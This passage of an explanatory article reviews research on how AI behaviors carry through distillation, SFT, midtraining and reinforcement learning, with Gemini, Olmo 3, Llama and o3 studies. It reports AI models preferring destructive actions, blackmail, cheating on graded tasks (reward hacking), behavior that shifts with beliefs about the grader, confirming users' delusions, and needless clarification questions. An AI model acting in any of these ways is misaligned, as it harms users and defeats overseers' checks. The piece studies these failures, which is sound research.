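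*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure. The teacher model preferred destructive actions, and keyword rules removed the obvious cases from its 1,200 recorded tasks. A language model then checked the rest and removed one more. Measured transfer to the students didn't fall, averaging 41.8% over three training runs compared with 35.5% before that check. In one run, the result went from 8.8% to 27.8% with only that record removed, which shows how much such results can vary by chance. Google's blackmail results were noisy too, so small differences between its runs mean little.

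In the same study, however, a teacher that learned to act destructively mainly after a trigger phrase passed none of this behavior to its student.

How well filtering works also seems to depend on how widely a trait is spread through the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted unwanted traits in the training data and tried several ways of suppressing them. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable than the other methods for broad, diffuse traits.

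### Teaching chosen traits

If teachers pass on bad habits through examples, they should be able to pass on good ones. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) present the two posts as part of a program to improve the behavior of Gemini models in production. They think methods that work on current models have a good chance of working on the next ones, which may do much of the AI research.

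Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes an experiment in which the team wrote a short list of traits it wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have, then produced two kinds of training data from the list.

The first kind imitated pre-training text: Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has these traits. Training on such text between pre-training and SFT is called midtraining. The second kind was SFT data. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented situations in which a trait would matter, then responded to them with instructions that described the trait. In a separate conversation, it revised each response to show the trait more naturally. The team removed the instructions before training, so Flash had to learn the behavior without them. They also mixed the new examples with Gemini's normal SFT data.

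All the new examples were single-turn requests for advice on difficult situations. The four tests were deliberately different:

- A simulated client tries to get the model, acting as a therapist, to confirm delusions.
- The model works with tools and can meet its target by breaking a constraint.
- The model handles emails and faces a conflict with its goal or a threat to its autonomy.
- An automated auditor spends five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait.

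SFT on the new examples improved results on all four, from mildly to significantly. Midtraining improved most of them, often on top of the gain from SFT. General abilities stayed about the same.

Midtraining was much better than SFT at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values. But the first midtrained models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks on midtraining before it helped, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities.

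The examples also had unintended effects. In an early version, the team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but so many contained a question that the model began asking for clarification even when the request was "What is 1+1?" Some versions also got worse at using tools because the new data contained no tool use, and in the tests this could look like a principled refusal.

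The team therefore used a language model to find recurring patterns in the dataset. One was an opening line that validated the user's feelings. Removing the examples with such openings reduced the share of the trained model's answers that began this way from 26% to 20%, but didn't change how often the model confirmed delusions. This was a milder version of the filtering problem, since most of the openings remained.

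The team also tried preference training, pairing each good answer with one written from instructions that left out the trait. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the good ones more likely. A modified version sometimes did slightly better than SFT but was harder to tune, and the team didn't think it was worth using.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a similar sequence of synthetic documents and chat transcripts for Claude models. Anthropic used the transcripts mainly to get the model used to conversation, whereas Google used its transcripts to teach the traits themselves.

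Google's post doesn't test whether the traits survive reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests something close to this with a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning, without safety training.

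On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good AI behavior and the one trained on bad behavior mostly scored alike, and in tasks with tools all three copies averaged about the same. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents, and in conversation it improved nearly every score. OpenAI's and Google's results don't conflict, because the part that worked most consistently for Google was teaching good behavior with example conversations, which OpenAI did not do.

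### Stage-by-stage tests on open models

Open models let outside researchers check whether Google's finding applies more widely. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7B version of Olmo 3 after each stage. The table shows how often its final answers to harmful requests were unsafe, according to an Anthropic model:

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
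|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |

SFT made by far the largest difference in both versions, but the later stages also had an effect. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the Instruct model's unsafe rate doubled over the stages after SFT.

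Olmo 3 also has versions that skipped SFT and were trained only with rewards. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% after a mix of tasks, 35.1% after math and 55.7% for a version labeled General. Rewards can therefore change a model's safety greatly in either direction. In the full pipelines, reward training started from a model that SFT had already changed.

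Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found a similar pattern in the positions models take on political and moral questions. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, pausing at intervals to ask them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of SFT data largely determined the outcome. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training Llama 3 3B on it raised the model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca's answers were 67% supportive. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and that of supportive answers by 15. Both datasets were intended to teach models to follow instructions, not to take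 positions.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with its starting version. They describe the further changes on two popular preference datasets as minimal. That description fits most topics, but on climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

The changes were small partly because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, the team built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised Llama's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO still changed almost nothing because its KL penalty held the model near the SFT version. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

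This suggests two reasons why Gemini's reward stage might leave safety behavior unchanged: the rewards may rarely distinguish between the behaviors in the tests, or a penalty may keep the model close to its SFT version. Google hasn't published enough about Gemini's rewards to show whether either is true.

### Rewards that act through the examples

The SFT-only models never went through reinforcement learning, but the models that wrote their examples may have. Google generates some of its training data with its own models. If an earlier Gemini learned from rewards to refuse a dangerous request and then wrote demonstrations for the next Gemini, SFT would teach the next one to refuse it too. Researchers who removed only the new model's reward stage would find that SFT had set the behavior.

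Google DeepMind's advice to developers draws on this possibility. Once a teacher model has learned a behavior, for instance through reinforcement learning, it is easier to transfer that behavior to later models. DeepSeek did this deliberately when it used a reward-trained model to write most of R1's examples. The WildChat result probably includes another case, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback before people recorded their conversations with it.

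The teacher-swapping experiments show that a student can pick up date confusion and blackmail from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired those behaviors. A direct test would compare students trained on its answers from just before and just after its reinforcement learning stage. If the two sets of students behaved alike, rewards would be an unlikely source, at least in that generation. The team's posts don't report such a test.

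### How far later rewards can move a model

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might preserve behavior learned during SFT. Suppose a model can complete a task calmly or while expressing distress, and the reward is 1 either way. At first, it succeeds calmly 30% of the time, succeeds while expressing distress 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.4.

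As in the French example, each behavior's adjustable number changes by its probability times its lead over the average reward. That gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for calm and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for distress. In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two behaviors with the same reward r,

rate of change of log(p₁ / p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) × (r − average reward)

The right-hand side stays positive as long as p₁ is larger and the model sometimes fails, so the gap between the more common behavior and the other one grows. This calculation has no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the RLHF optimum keeps the two behaviors in their original proportions. In both cases, the behavior that was more common after SFT remains more common.

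Unequal rewards can reverse it. Suppose honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always passes the check, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. If the model starts with 30% honest work, 5% cheating and 65% failure, the updates are about +0.15 for honest work and +0.04 for cheating. Honest work grows faster at first because the model tries it more often. Once the model works honestly 95% of the time and cheats 5%, the average reward is 0.81. The reward for honest work is now slightly below that average and the reward for cheating is well above it, so further training favors cheating.

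The example has only three behaviors and one task, and Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England, doesn't offer it as proof that large models behave this way. But it suggests that a short reward stage could leave a model's habits in place while a longer one changes them. Geodesic argues that long reinforcement learning on extended tasks may be the most important source of misaligned behavior, and plans to test how well different starting points resist it.

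OpenAI's o3 gives this concern some support. Over a long run without safety training, its behavior came to depend much more on what it believed its grader rewarded. Google's coding test counts how often Gemini cheats but doesn't vary the model's beliefs about the grader, so two versions could cheat equally often and still differ in how much their behavior depends on those beliefs.
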